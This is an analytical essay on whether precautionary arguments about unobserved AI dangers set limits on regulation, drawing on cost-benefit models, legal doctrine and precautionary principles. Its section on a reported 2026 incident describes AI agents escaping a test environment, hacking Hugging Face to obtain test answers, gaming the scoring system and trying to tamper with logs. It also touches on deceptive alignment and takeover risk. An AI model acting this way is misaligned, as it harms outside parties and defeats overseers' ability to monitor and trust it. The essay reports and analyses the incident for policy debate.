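# Whether arguments from AI dangers not yet observed set any limit on the restrictions they justify

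## The argument for acting early and the demand for a limit

Many proposals to restrict artificial intelligence aim to prevent harms that have not yet happened, such as a biological attack by someone with an AI model's help, or AI systems escaping human control. Supporters say governments have to act before such a disaster because afterwards it would be too late. Critics answer that this reasoning can justify almost any restriction. They ask why a merely possible catastrophe would justify mandatory safety tests but not licensing developers, rationing computing power or halting research worldwide. The dispute is over whether the argument for acting early itself sets any limit on the restrictions it can justify.

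Most of the proposals concern frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Developers train these models with software that adjusts billions of numerical parameters, called weights, until the model performs well on large amounts of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Regulators are interested in it because they can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet. Others publish them as open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter, and which the developer cannot withdraw from people who have copies.

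### The lead-time argument

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, supplied most of the parts. Experts disagree about how likely human extinction is, Bengio grants, but an outcome that bad deserves special attention anyway. Nobody knows when AI will match human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Laws, regulatory bodies and treaties, meanwhile, take years or decades to set up. With the steps written out, the argument runs like this:

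1. Some harms from advanced AI may be irreversible.
2. Clear warning of them may come late.
3. Effective restrictions take a long time to prepare.
4. So if society waits for proof, the restrictions may arrive after the harm.
5. Therefore society must begin to act before it has proof.

This lead-time argument compares two lengths of time. Let W be the time between the first convincing evidence of a danger and the harm itself, and let L be the time it takes to prepare a restriction. If L is shorter than W, people can wait for the evidence and still prepare the restriction in time. If L is longer, the restriction comes L − W too late. For example, if a treaty takes five years to prepare and the evidence appears one year before the disaster, negotiators who wait for the evidence will finish four years after the disaster. Lateness is tolerable when people can repair the damage and do better next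 time, which is why the argument depends on Premise 1.

The argument from lead time justifies starting early only on measures that are slow to prepare, so it is narrower than it tends to sound in public debate. If a government can forbid the release of a model within a week, lead time gives it no reason to do so before the evidence arrives, though it may well have reason to draft the order and train the inspectors. The argument also applies to measures other than restrictions, such as hardening hospitals and power grids against attack, which takes years too.

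Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has since brought much shorter timescales into the argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He feared catastrophic damage within six to twelve months and called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without necessarily stopping it. But if warning comes months ahead and preparation takes years, most laws and treaties are already late. That may be why Amodei's plan begins with a step Anthropic can take alone, which is to give outside evaluators continuing access to the company much like an employee's. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Karen Kornbluh (2026) concluded instead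 that democratic government needs quicker instruments. This turns a claim about timing into a claim about how much power governments should have, which is where critics start asking for limits.

### What a limiting principle is

A limiting principle is a rule, drawn from an argument's own reasons, for telling which further conclusions the argument does not support. Lawyers use the term often, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Lopez* (1995) shows why. Congress had made it a federal crime to possess a gun near a school. The government defended the law under Congress's constitutional power to regulate commerce among the states. It argued that guns in schools lead to violent crime, which raises insurance costs and discourages travel, and that frightened pupils learn less and become less productive adults. The majority struck down the law, objecting that the same reasoning would let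 Congress regulate marriage, divorce, child custody and the school curriculum, and that the justices were "hard pressed to posit any activity" Congress could not reach.

Justice Breyer, in dissent, suggested that family law and certain aspects of education might lie outside Congress's power. The majority called these limits "devoid of substance" because his reasoning applied to family law and education just as well as it did to guns. The same test applies to AI. Someone who argues for a legal maximum on training compute and adds that nobody wants to ban research has stated a limit, but it is a limiting principle only if the reasons for the maximum don't apply to research.

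*Why Broccoli?*, by Mark Rosen and Christopher Schmidt, gives some reason to doubt that it is fair to demand such a principle in advance. They studied the challenge to the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, in which opponents asked whether a Congress that could make people buy insurance could also make them buy broccoli. All the justices felt obliged to answer with a limiting principle. Rosen and Schmidt regard this as a break with the Court's usual practice of judging the measure before it and declining to state a general limit until several cases have come up.

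Proponents of AI restrictions could likewise argue that a testing requirement should be judged on its own merits, with more extreme hypothetical rules, like the broccoli mandate, left for later. This reply is weaker for them than for a court, because a court can wait for the next case. If they say there is no time to learn about the dangers from experience, they cannot easily promise to learn the limits of restriction that way. They can still say that experience with rules is safer to acquire than experience with disasters, so the reply keeps some force, at least for rules that are easy to repeal.

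### The range of measures

The proposals in circulation run roughly from light to severe.

| Measure | What it requires or forbids |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers report their safety plans, test results and accidents |
| Testing | Developers or outside evaluators check a model for dangerous abilities before release |
| Licensing | Nobody may train or release certain models without a permit |
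| Compute caps | The law sets a maximum on training compute, or on the computing power used for AI research |
| Limits on open weights | Developers may not publish the weights of certain models |
| Chip monitoring | Authorities track where AI chips are and what their owners use them for |
| A pause | Developers stop building more capable models, in one country or everywhere |
| Limits on research | The law restricts which experiments people may run or which findings they may publish |

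The order is debatable. Chip monitoring alone forbids nothing, but it may affect every owner of a large computing cluster, and a worldwide compute cap would be hard to enforce without it. A three-month pause might be less burdensome than a permanent licensing regime. Limits on research come last because they apply at the earliest stage, restricting what people may find out rather than what they may sell. Even these limits are now under discussion. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes a second essay by Amodei that proposes a legal "speed limit" on AI building the next AI. Anthropic already runs a 14-day version of it internally.

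### Kapoor and Narayanan's challenge

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the best-developed demand for a limit. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they argued that society can manage AI much as it managed earlier general-purpose technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson agreed about jobs but not about safety. He wrote that AI has dangerous abilities that even its developers do not foresee and that this justifies "extraordinary" regulation, but he did not say exactly which regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a May 2026 essay for the institute, where they gave their own definition of extraordinary regulation.

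On their account, an intervention is more extraordinary the more it has of three features. First, it is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harms, especially when a less restrictive alternative exists. Second, it restricts the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, as when a rule against releasing a model restricts the company and its honest customers because a criminal would misuse it. Third, it bypasses the normal processes of governance, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order. An intervention need not have all three features, and precaution is sometimes warranted, but each additional feature raises the standard of justification.

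Kapoor and Narayanan place voluntary testing before release low on this scale, and they call American export controls on chips a modest intervention. They place restrictions on open weights high on the scale, along with licensing regimes that give a government continuing authority over which models may be released.

The scale has a peculiarity. Any measure that rests on the lead-time argument is precautionary by construction, so that mark cannot separate one such measure from another. The other two ask who bears the burden and how the rule came about. How severe the rule is enters only indirectly. A pause that a legislature debated and voted for would avoid the charge of bypassing normal process, while a small reporting duty imposed by emergency order would not. A proponent could therefore satisfy much of the definition by going through parliaments, and still end up with a very heavy restriction.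 (Going through parliaments is slow, of course, which is where the lead-time argument came in.)

Kapoor and Narayanan ask proponents of extraordinary interventions where they would draw the line, and whether they would restrict open-weight models, require government approval for every new release, or restrict the movement of AI researchers between countries. If proponents cannot say, it is reasonable to expect demands for government power to keep escalating as AI improves. Strictly, Kapoor and Narayanan ask for less than the majority in *Lopez* did, because a proponent could name a line without having any reason for drawing it there.

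### Three versions of the charge

The complaint that the lead-time argument has no stopping point runs together three claims that need quite different evidence.

Step 5 concludes only that society must begin to act. The logical version, on which the premises support any restriction, is partly right, because steps 1 to 4 do not rule out a worldwide pause, though they do not establish the case for one either. To justify a particular measure, a proponent has to add that it would reduce the danger, that a lighter one would not be enough, and that its drawbacks are bearable. Any limit has to come from these added premises.

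Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (late 2026) shares much of Amodei's alarm and calls for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiating an international slowdown. Amodei, whom Lifland quotes, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. The two disagree about how long it would take to learn to make very powerful AI safe, which Lifland puts at many years, and about how much depends on an agreement with China. Neither point is among the five steps of the lead-time argument, so a person can accept that argument and reject a pause without contradiction. But that rejection is only as firm as the beliefs behind it. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible.

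The technical version is that governments will have to keep tightening any limit for it to stay effective. Training methods improve and hardware gets cheaper, so a given capability becomes available to more people. Narayanan and Kapoor expected in 2025 that surveillance of data centres would become less practical as training costs fell, and that effective restrictions would need "increasingly draconian measures". If the training compute needed for a dangerous capability halves every year, it falls to an eighth in three years. A rule meant to catch that capability must then cover developers with an eighth of the compute, of whom there are many more. Nuclear weapons are different, on Kapoor and Narayanan's account, because they depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around.

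A proponent with a principled limit could still face this problem, and would then have to give up either the limit or the aim. The pressure to tighten never ends if a government wants to keep a capability out of the wrong hands permanently, but a government that wants to give software makers a few months to repair their products can let the restriction lapse afterwards. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that such a delay can help defenders.

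The political version is that institutions' powers grow once granted. The business newsletter Stratechery, on its *Hugging Face* page, dismissed Amodei's pacing plan as a proposal that "seems mostly geared to political control of AI". Kapoor and Narayanan worry about a permanent expansion of government power over what people may build, publish and research, and they count the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk among the early signs. Their historical examples give this worry mixed support. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, a US Senate bill would at first have criminalised putting any bomb-making information on the internet, but it passed in a much narrower form. The government also restricted encryption software, but courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back. Only their third case, the growth of FBI surveillance after the terrorism that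 followed the invention of dynamite, clearly shows powers that expanded and stayed. Three examples are too few to confirm or refute the claim that powers grow. The good intentions of today's proponents don't refute it either, because it is about what later officials will do.

### Unobserved and unobservable dangers

How damaging the charge is depends partly on the kind of unseen danger a restriction addresses. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and the 2% reflected what astronomers did not yet know. Further measurements resolved the question. A 10% forecast of nuclear war within a decade is different, because no amount of observation today will settle what happens. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when its true size may be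 zero and research could establish whether it is. They place catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and does enormous damage, in this category. Evidence could confirm such a risk as well as dispel it, even though the word "speculative" sounds dismissive.

A danger that nobody could ever observe differs from one not yet observed, because a restriction based on it could have no end. Suppose someone believes that a clever enough AI would behave perfectly in every test until it was strong enough to strike. Both good and bad behaviour in tests would then be signs of danger, so no finding could count as a reason to lift the restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this idea under its usual name, deceptive alignment. They reply that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, and that evaluators routinely look for it and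 can examine a model's internal workings. If that is right, the hypothesis is at least partly testable, and proponents do not have to defend the untestable version of the argument.

Bengio sets the burden of proof high, asking for very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about, but he also says what is missing: a technical method for demonstrably controlling advanced AI systems. Such a method would be hard to produce, but a laboratory could in principle do it.

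The critics' position is also conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference lecture from July, Narayanan (2026) said that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. By November, Kornbluh was reporting a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. Narayanan's phrase doesn't specify what rate of improvement would count as a discontinuity, so the two sides could agree on the measurement and still disagree about whether a discontinuity has occurred.

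### The warning signs of summer 2026

Part of the argument stopped being hypothetical in July 2026. On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools on its own. The company did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the models behind the attack were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

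OpenAI (2026) reported that it had been running an internal test of its models' hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models broke out of the test environment, reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI described them as intent on a narrow testing goal. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, found that about 1,200 agents were involved. Ryan Greenblatt (2026) summarised the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. He wrote that the agents had a general method of cheating within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. Amodei noted that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, and added that similar but less severe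 incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

AI agents are now known to sometimes attack outsiders, unasked, in pursuit of a goal, so justifying a response to that danger doesn't require the lead-time argument. It is less clear whether the incident supports the premise that warning comes late. Hugging Face spent days not knowing whose agent had attacked it, which is some support. But the incident did give warning before any catastrophe. Hugging Face's security team stopped the intrusion, OpenAI's staff independently noticed the strange activity, and the public had an explanation about two weeks after the agents began.

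Commentators disagree over what the warning concerned. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, gave the version that most newspaper readers will have seen. Dan Shipper, the chief executive of the media company Every, thought this missed the point. In Every's *Agents Find a Way* (2026), he described the incident as a leak rather than a heist, because OpenAI had taken a model trained to be unusually persistent and removed its safeguards against hacking. On Shipper's reading the incident was still not harmless, but it supports different measures. If the main fault lay in containment, the natural remedies are stronger test environments and outside inspection, which are among the lighter restrictions, and the incident adds little to the case for a pause.

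Amodei also argued that a swarm with the same degree of misalignment and greater capabilities could do catastrophic damage, perhaps by taking over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. This step, which the case for pacing needs, combines two forecasts, that capabilities will keep growing quickly and that misalignment will not shrink as they do. There is good evidence for the first, but the second depends on what developers do next, including the lessons they draw from July. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, has gone further with a forecast of his own, warning of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months, as Kornbluh reports.

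The incident also fits poorly with Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint that restrictions fall on companies when malicious users are at fault. It involved no malicious user, and a company's own models did the damage during its own test. A rule about how companies contain and test their models would therefore address a demonstrated harm and burden the party responsible for it. Such a rule now sits lower on Kapoor and Narayanan's scale than it did in May. A pause, or a ban on publishing weights, would still have to be justified by a catastrophe that nobody has seen.

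## Whether weighing costs against benefits sets a limit

To justify a particular restriction, a proponent must add premises to the lead-time argument, and cost-benefit analysis is an attempt to quantify them. Governments use it to decide, for example, whether a safer road junction is worth the money. A measure fails the analysis if its costs exceed its benefits, but the simplest version rules out almost nothing when human extinction is among the possible harms.

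### The simple rule

In that version, a government should adopt a restriction if

(reduction in the probability of catastrophe) × (loss if it happens) > cost of the restriction.

Economists price the loss using the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use a figure close to that.

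In an invented example, eight billion lives valued at $10 million each are worth $80,000 trillion in total. A restriction that cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth $800 trillion, several times what the whole world produces in a year. Even a cut of a hundredth of a point is worth $8 trillion. By this rule almost no cost is too high, and a licensing regime or a worldwide pause passes as long as its proponents can credit it with a cut of one percentage point.

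The American figure is too high for the world as a whole, because poorer people can afford to pay less for safety, but dividing it by ten still leaves $80 trillion. A better reason for caution is that the $800 trillion is based on the value of people's whole remaining lives, while world output is measured per year. The Stanford economist Charles Jones does the same calculation per person in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, compared with a GDP of about $85,000 per person. Jones then spreads the payment over the ten or twenty years before the danger might arrive and gets 5–10% of income a year, before accounting for how well the spending would work. That is a large share of income, but far less than the claim that "no cost is too high" would allow.

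### Pascal's mugging and the dismal theorem

Weighing costs against benefits gives stranger results when the stakes have no upper bound. Suppose an unarmed man asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a trillion lives in return. You are almost sure he is lying, but if you decide by multiplying probabilities by stakes, he can always name a number of lives large enough to outweigh your doubts. Anyone else could then take your money the same way. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God.

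A 1% risk of extinction is too large to count as a Pascal's mugging, since people insure their houses against smaller risks, but the stakes are similar if one counts everybody who might ever be born. Narayanan and Kapoor made the comparison with Pascal in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Shulman and Thornley, who are much more worried about catastrophe, see the problem too. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, they concede that the argument from future generations "overshoots", because it tells the present generation to reduce the risk even at extreme cost to itself. They conclude that democratic governments cannot use it and propose ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, which they say already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Such an analysis sets one limit on restrictions, because it bounds the stakes.

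Bounding the stakes may not be enough. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed how expected losses can become infinite without any promise of magic. He asked how much people today should give up to secure one extra unit of consumption for people in the future. The poorer those people might be, the more the unit is worth. If consumption today is 1 and future consumption is C, the extra unit is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. When η is 2, the unit is worth four times as much if future consumption is half of today's, and 10,000 times as much if it is a hundredth. The unit's expected value is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability.

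If the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve with a known spread, the probabilities of worse disasters shrink faster than the value of the extra unit grows, and the sum is finite. But people have to estimate the spread from a finite number of observations, and they have seen very few disasters. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the bell curve into a distribution with "fat tails", in which the probability of a disaster shrinks only as a power of its size. The value of the extra unit still grows exponentially, and exponential growth eventually outpaces any power, so the sum is infinite for any finite number of observations.

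To get a usable number, Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption, at the point where people die, and tied it to the value of life. The minimum is about 1% of today's consumption if a life is worth 100 times a year's consumption, and about 0.1% if it is worth 1,000 times. With η at 2, moving from the first minimum to the second makes the worst outcome count roughly a hundred times as much. Under the dismal theorem, the number grows without limit as the value of life does. Weitzman called the theorem a strong form of a "generalized precautionary principle".

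William Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only if the probability distribution has fat tails and the loss has no ceiling, conditions that many uncertain situations do not meet. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman agreed that cutting off the tail or capping the loss removes the infinity, but said the result is still a very large number that depends on where the analyst sets the cutoff or cap.

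For AI, Nordhaus's reply defeats the infinite version, at least for a government that counts only people now alive. The worst loss in the illustration is $80,000 trillion, which is huge but finite. Weitzman's complaint about arbitrary cut-offs still applies, because somebody had to choose to value a life at $10 million and to leave out later generations. But even if the theorem held, it would be a poor argument for any particular restriction. If an AI disaster and a tyranny set up to prevent one both carry infinite expected losses, the calculation gives no reason to prefer either. Weitzman did not think the theorem necessarily required super-radical changes at once, even on climate.

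### Counting the danger on both sides

The simple rule also makes three more ordinary mistakes. It credits a severe measure with risk that a milder one has already removed. It counts the direct cost and ignores the benefits that the measure delays. And it assumes that restrictions can only make catastrophe less likely. A corrected rule judges each further measure by its net effect:

(catastrophic risk removed beyond existing measures − catastrophic risk created) × loss − benefits delayed − direct cost.

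If the result is positive, the measure passes. (The formula treats the two catastrophes as equally bad. An analyst who thinks otherwise can price them separately.)

The benefits a restriction delays can be as large as the risks it is meant to reduce. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might cure most of what kills them. At $10 million per life, a year of those deaths comes to about $620 trillion. That figure overstates the cost of a year's delay, since many of the dead are old and nobody knows what superintelligence would cure. But a proponent who values lives at $10 million when a restriction saves them can hardly reject that value when the restriction delays a cure. Unless it is adjusted for age and uncertainty, the calculation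 that justifies almost any restriction could also be used to rule out almost any delay.

The risk that restrictions create matters more for the question of limits. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, the blogger thedavidsj objects to the way advocates of slowing AI describe the choice as one between a large risk of extinction and a harmless delay. Whether the delay is harmless depends on how a government enforces it. Whoever controlled the world's computing power would have great power over everyone else and might use it to make their rule permanent, especially while democracies are already weakening. The resulting society could be worse than extinction if it contained enough suffering.

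The author, who played a leading part in advising the US government on its chip export controls, also rejects the comparison with uranium. A state can monitor uranium without monitoring the people who use the electricity. But AI chips are themselves general-purpose machines, and months of searching turned up no technical way to catch only the dangerous uses without invading everyone else's privacy. The author still thinks some export controls are justifiable, as are rules requiring sellers to verify their customers' identities.

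Bostrom adds other ways a pause could backfire. An exemption for national security might move AI work into the military, which has less democratic oversight. Chips and algorithms might keep improving while large projects were paused, making progress dangerously fast once the pause ended. A brief moratorium might also become permanent.

The risk that restrictions on AI lead to tyranny depends heavily on the measure. It is close to nothing for a duty to test models but could be serious for permanent control over all computing. Regulation helped to make new nuclear power stations so expensive in the United States that companies started almost none for three decades, and the country did not become a police state. It is evidently possible to stop one industry without controlling everybody. But nuclear power stations are large and hard to hide, so this example is much less reassuring about a long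 worldwide ban on something that may one day run on ordinary computers.

This gives the corrected rule a limit that the simple one lacks. If lasting tyranny is as bad as extinction, a measure that removes one percentage point of extinction risk but adds 1.2 points of tyranny risk fails, whether the loss from either is $1 trillion or $80,000 trillion. A larger loss can't justify the measure, because it increases the expected harm in proportion to the expected benefit. This is a limiting principle in the strict sense, since the concern that motivates restriction also rules some restrictions out.

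As a second invented example of the rule, suppose that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 2%. A testing rule would lower it to 1.5%, and a worldwide halt, enforced through control of all large computers, would lower it to 0.5%. Suppose also that lasting tyranny is as bad as extinction, so that each percentage point of risk of either is valued at $800 trillion.

| | Testing rule | Worldwide halt, added to the testing rule |
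|---|---|---|
| Risk of AI catastrophe | falls from 2% to 1.5% | falls from 1.5% to 0.5% |
| Value of the risk removed | $400 trillion | $800 trillion |
| Risk of lasting tyranny created | 0.01 points, or $8 trillion | 0.8 points, or $640 trillion |
| Benefits delayed | $20 trillion | $300 trillion |
| Direct cost | $1 trillion | $50 trillion |
| Net result | +$371 trillion | −$190 trillion |

The testing rule passes easily and the halt fails. Both would have passed under the simple rule, which would have counted the whole fall from 2% to 0.5%, worth $1,200 trillion, as a benefit of the halt and compared it with a direct cost of $50 trillion. But the halt's failure depends on the estimate of the tyranny risk it creates. If that risk were 0.5 points instead of 0.8, the halt would pass by $50 trillion, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would settle which figure is right.

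### Two economic models

More careful models do give finite answers. Jones asks how much a society should spend each year on making AI safer, assuming that companies will develop AI anyway. People in the model divide their income between consumption and safety. They face a single risk of extinction at the end of a period, ten years in the main case. Each further dollar spent on safety removes less risk than the last, and giving up each further dollar of consumption hurts more, so beyond some point they should not spend more on safety.

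In Jones's main case, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones values a life at $10 million, about 180 times a year's consumption per person, and gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk lowers the recommended spending to 8.3% of GDP, and doubling it raises the spending to 23.2%. Giving weight to future people equal in number to those alive today raises the main-case figure to 29.5%. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during Covid-19, when the risk of death was around 0.3%, although Jones does not claim that this was the right amount.

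Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk anywhere between zero and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in about a third of the runs it was nothing, typically because a low risk coincided with poor methods for reducing it. With the other assumptions of the main case unchanged, Jones's formula implies that spending should fall to zero once the initial risk is below roughly 0.24%. So an argument from an extinction nobody has observed can set a calculable limit on the spending it justifies.

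Proponents of a pause cannot use the 15.8% figure to justify one, though, because spending on safety research in Jones's model doesn't delay medicines or give anyone control over other people's computers. *The AI Dilemma*, an earlier paper by Jones, modelled how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. It found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also makes people live longer. Tom Houlden's extension of that paper (2024) added the options of pausing for safety work and of growing without advanced AI, which weakened the case for accepting high risks.

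Bostrom treats the length of the delay as the choice to be made, but the paper starts with a simpler choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years of life, the cut-off falls to about 33%.

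Waiting allows time for safety research, but people die in the meantime. Let p be the risk of launching today and r the yearly rate at which research reduces it. Let m₀ be the present death rate, 1/40 a year, and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The best delay in years is then

(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months.

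Small changes to the assumptions can move the answer a very long way. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these cases:

| Initial risk and yearly safety progress | All years of life count equally | Future years discounted at 3% | Discounted, with life after success twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% risk, 10% progress | 8 months | 2.6 years | launch at once |
| 50% risk, 10% progress | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
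| 50% risk, 1% progress | launch at once | 29.1 years | launch at once |
| 80% risk, 0.1% progress | launch at once | 612 years | 122 years |

Discounting means giving less weight to years further in the future. It shrinks the value of a very long life after success, while a death next year still counts almost in full, so it usually favours waiting. In the last row, a standard discount rate changes the result from an immediate launch to a delay of six centuries. The delays vary much less when safety research progresses quickly, and most are then short.

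Bostrom's results also depend on counting only people who are already alive. Someone who cares about all later generations would readily accept a few more decades of ordinary deaths in exchange for a safer launch. Bostrom leaves that calculation for later work and says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead* (2026), nevertheless read the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström called "abhorrent". The paper and the reaction to it suggest that whose interests are counted can matter as much as the estimate of risk.

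### Probabilities nobody can measure

All these calculations need a probability of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2024 essay that no available estimate is good enough for public policy, and that giving one makes a guess look like a measurement. They describe three ways a forecaster could justify a number to a sceptic.

One way to estimate the probability of extinction by AI is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough. Another is to calculate it from a trusted theory. This works for asteroids because the physics is known, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. The remaining option is to rely on the judgement of a forecaster with a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such a record shows almost nothing about how accurate the forecaster is on very rare events. They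 imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Telling from their scores which was better would take around a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

Estimates of the risk differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in general forecasting methods, tried to persuade one another. The median expert put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. Few people changed their minds. The figures are four years old, and incidents like the Hugging Face attack have since provided evidence about how agents misbehave, but nobody can calculate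 a rate of extinction from those incidents.

Whether a restriction passes can depend on whose estimate of the initial risk is used. Suppose the proportions and other costs are the same as in the second illustration, so that the testing rule removes a quarter of the initial risk and the halt removes a further half. At the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, the testing rule passes and the halt fails badly. At the experts' median of 3%, both pass. The halt starts to pass at about 2.5%. The rule would hardly limit people who think catastrophe almost certain, as Bostrom says Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do. At an initial risk of 90%, it would justify the same halt even if the halt added more than 40 percentage points of tyranny risk. The critics are therefore wrong that the rule sets no limit, but their charge is close to right about what people with such high estimates could use it to justify.

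The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government cannot avoid assuming a probability. If it declines to restrict AI because the estimates are poor, it acts as if the expected harm from AI were smaller than the harm from restricting it. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a judgement of probability, without giving a number, when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. This reply is correct, but it shows only that everybody is guessing, which is not enough to support a restriction.

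The remaining dispute is over who has to prove what. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously. Because wrongly dismissing an extinction risk would be the worst of errors, Price puts the heavier burden on those who want to set the risk aside. As a crude upper limit on acceptable risk, Price suggests the safety of commercial flight, about one serious accident in 10 million flights. If forecasters cannot show that they can tell 1% from one in a million, nobody could use forecasts to show that AI had met that standard, and a restriction that could be lifted only with such proof would never end. Price does not propose such a restriction. The rule is about which dangers deserve attention, and people can decide to investigate a danger without committing to a worldwide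 halt.

Narayanan and Kapoor instead put the burden of justifying risk estimates on those who want restrictions. They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help "even if the risk is negligible". That last condition is strict enough to exclude the testing rule in the illustration, whose costs exceed its benefits when the initial risk falls below about 0.15%. A policy that would be worth having even with no AI catastrophe to prevent doesn't need the lead-time argument.

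The two positions are closer than they seem, because both put the burden of proof on the side whose mistake would do more damage. Price's own example of a fair burden is the criminal trial, where the prosecution carries it because convicting an innocent person is so bad. For a testing rule that a legislature can repeal, wrongly restricting is the smaller mistake, so a modest probability of catastrophe should be enough to justify the rule. For a worldwide halt that might end in permanent control, either mistake could be irreversible. We then cannot use this principle to decide who bears the burden until someone has estimated the two risks, and Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can justify such estimates.

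## Limits from the precautionary principle and the law

Regulators often have to make decisions about dangers without a defensible estimate of their probability. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for such decisions, informally summed up as "better safe than sorry". Supporters cite asbestos, a historical example of the lead-time argument. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts, governments waited for proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by then it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Philosophers, officials and judges have spent decades trying to limit precaution, and some of their limits might apply to AI.

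### Weak and strong forms

The best-known weak form of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992. Under it, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. They may still decline to act for other reasons, so a government that decided against licensing AI developers because licensing would be expensive or ineffective would comply fully.

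About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger form of the principle at the Wingspread conference in 1998. Under their version, society should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, and whoever wants to carry on the activity bears the burden of proof. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacks an even stronger version, under which the government must regulate whenever harm to people or nature is possible, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost.

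Sunstein objects that this version "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", as he wrote in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*. If a company asks permission to train a new model, the government must refuse, because the model might help somebody make a pathogen. But the model might also help somebody make a vaccine, so refusing poses a possible risk to health as well, and the government must not refuse. According to Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics project at the University of Texas, Sunstein gives loss aversion as one reason people still find the principle useful. People mind the losses a new technology may bring more than the benefits they would forgo by controlling it.

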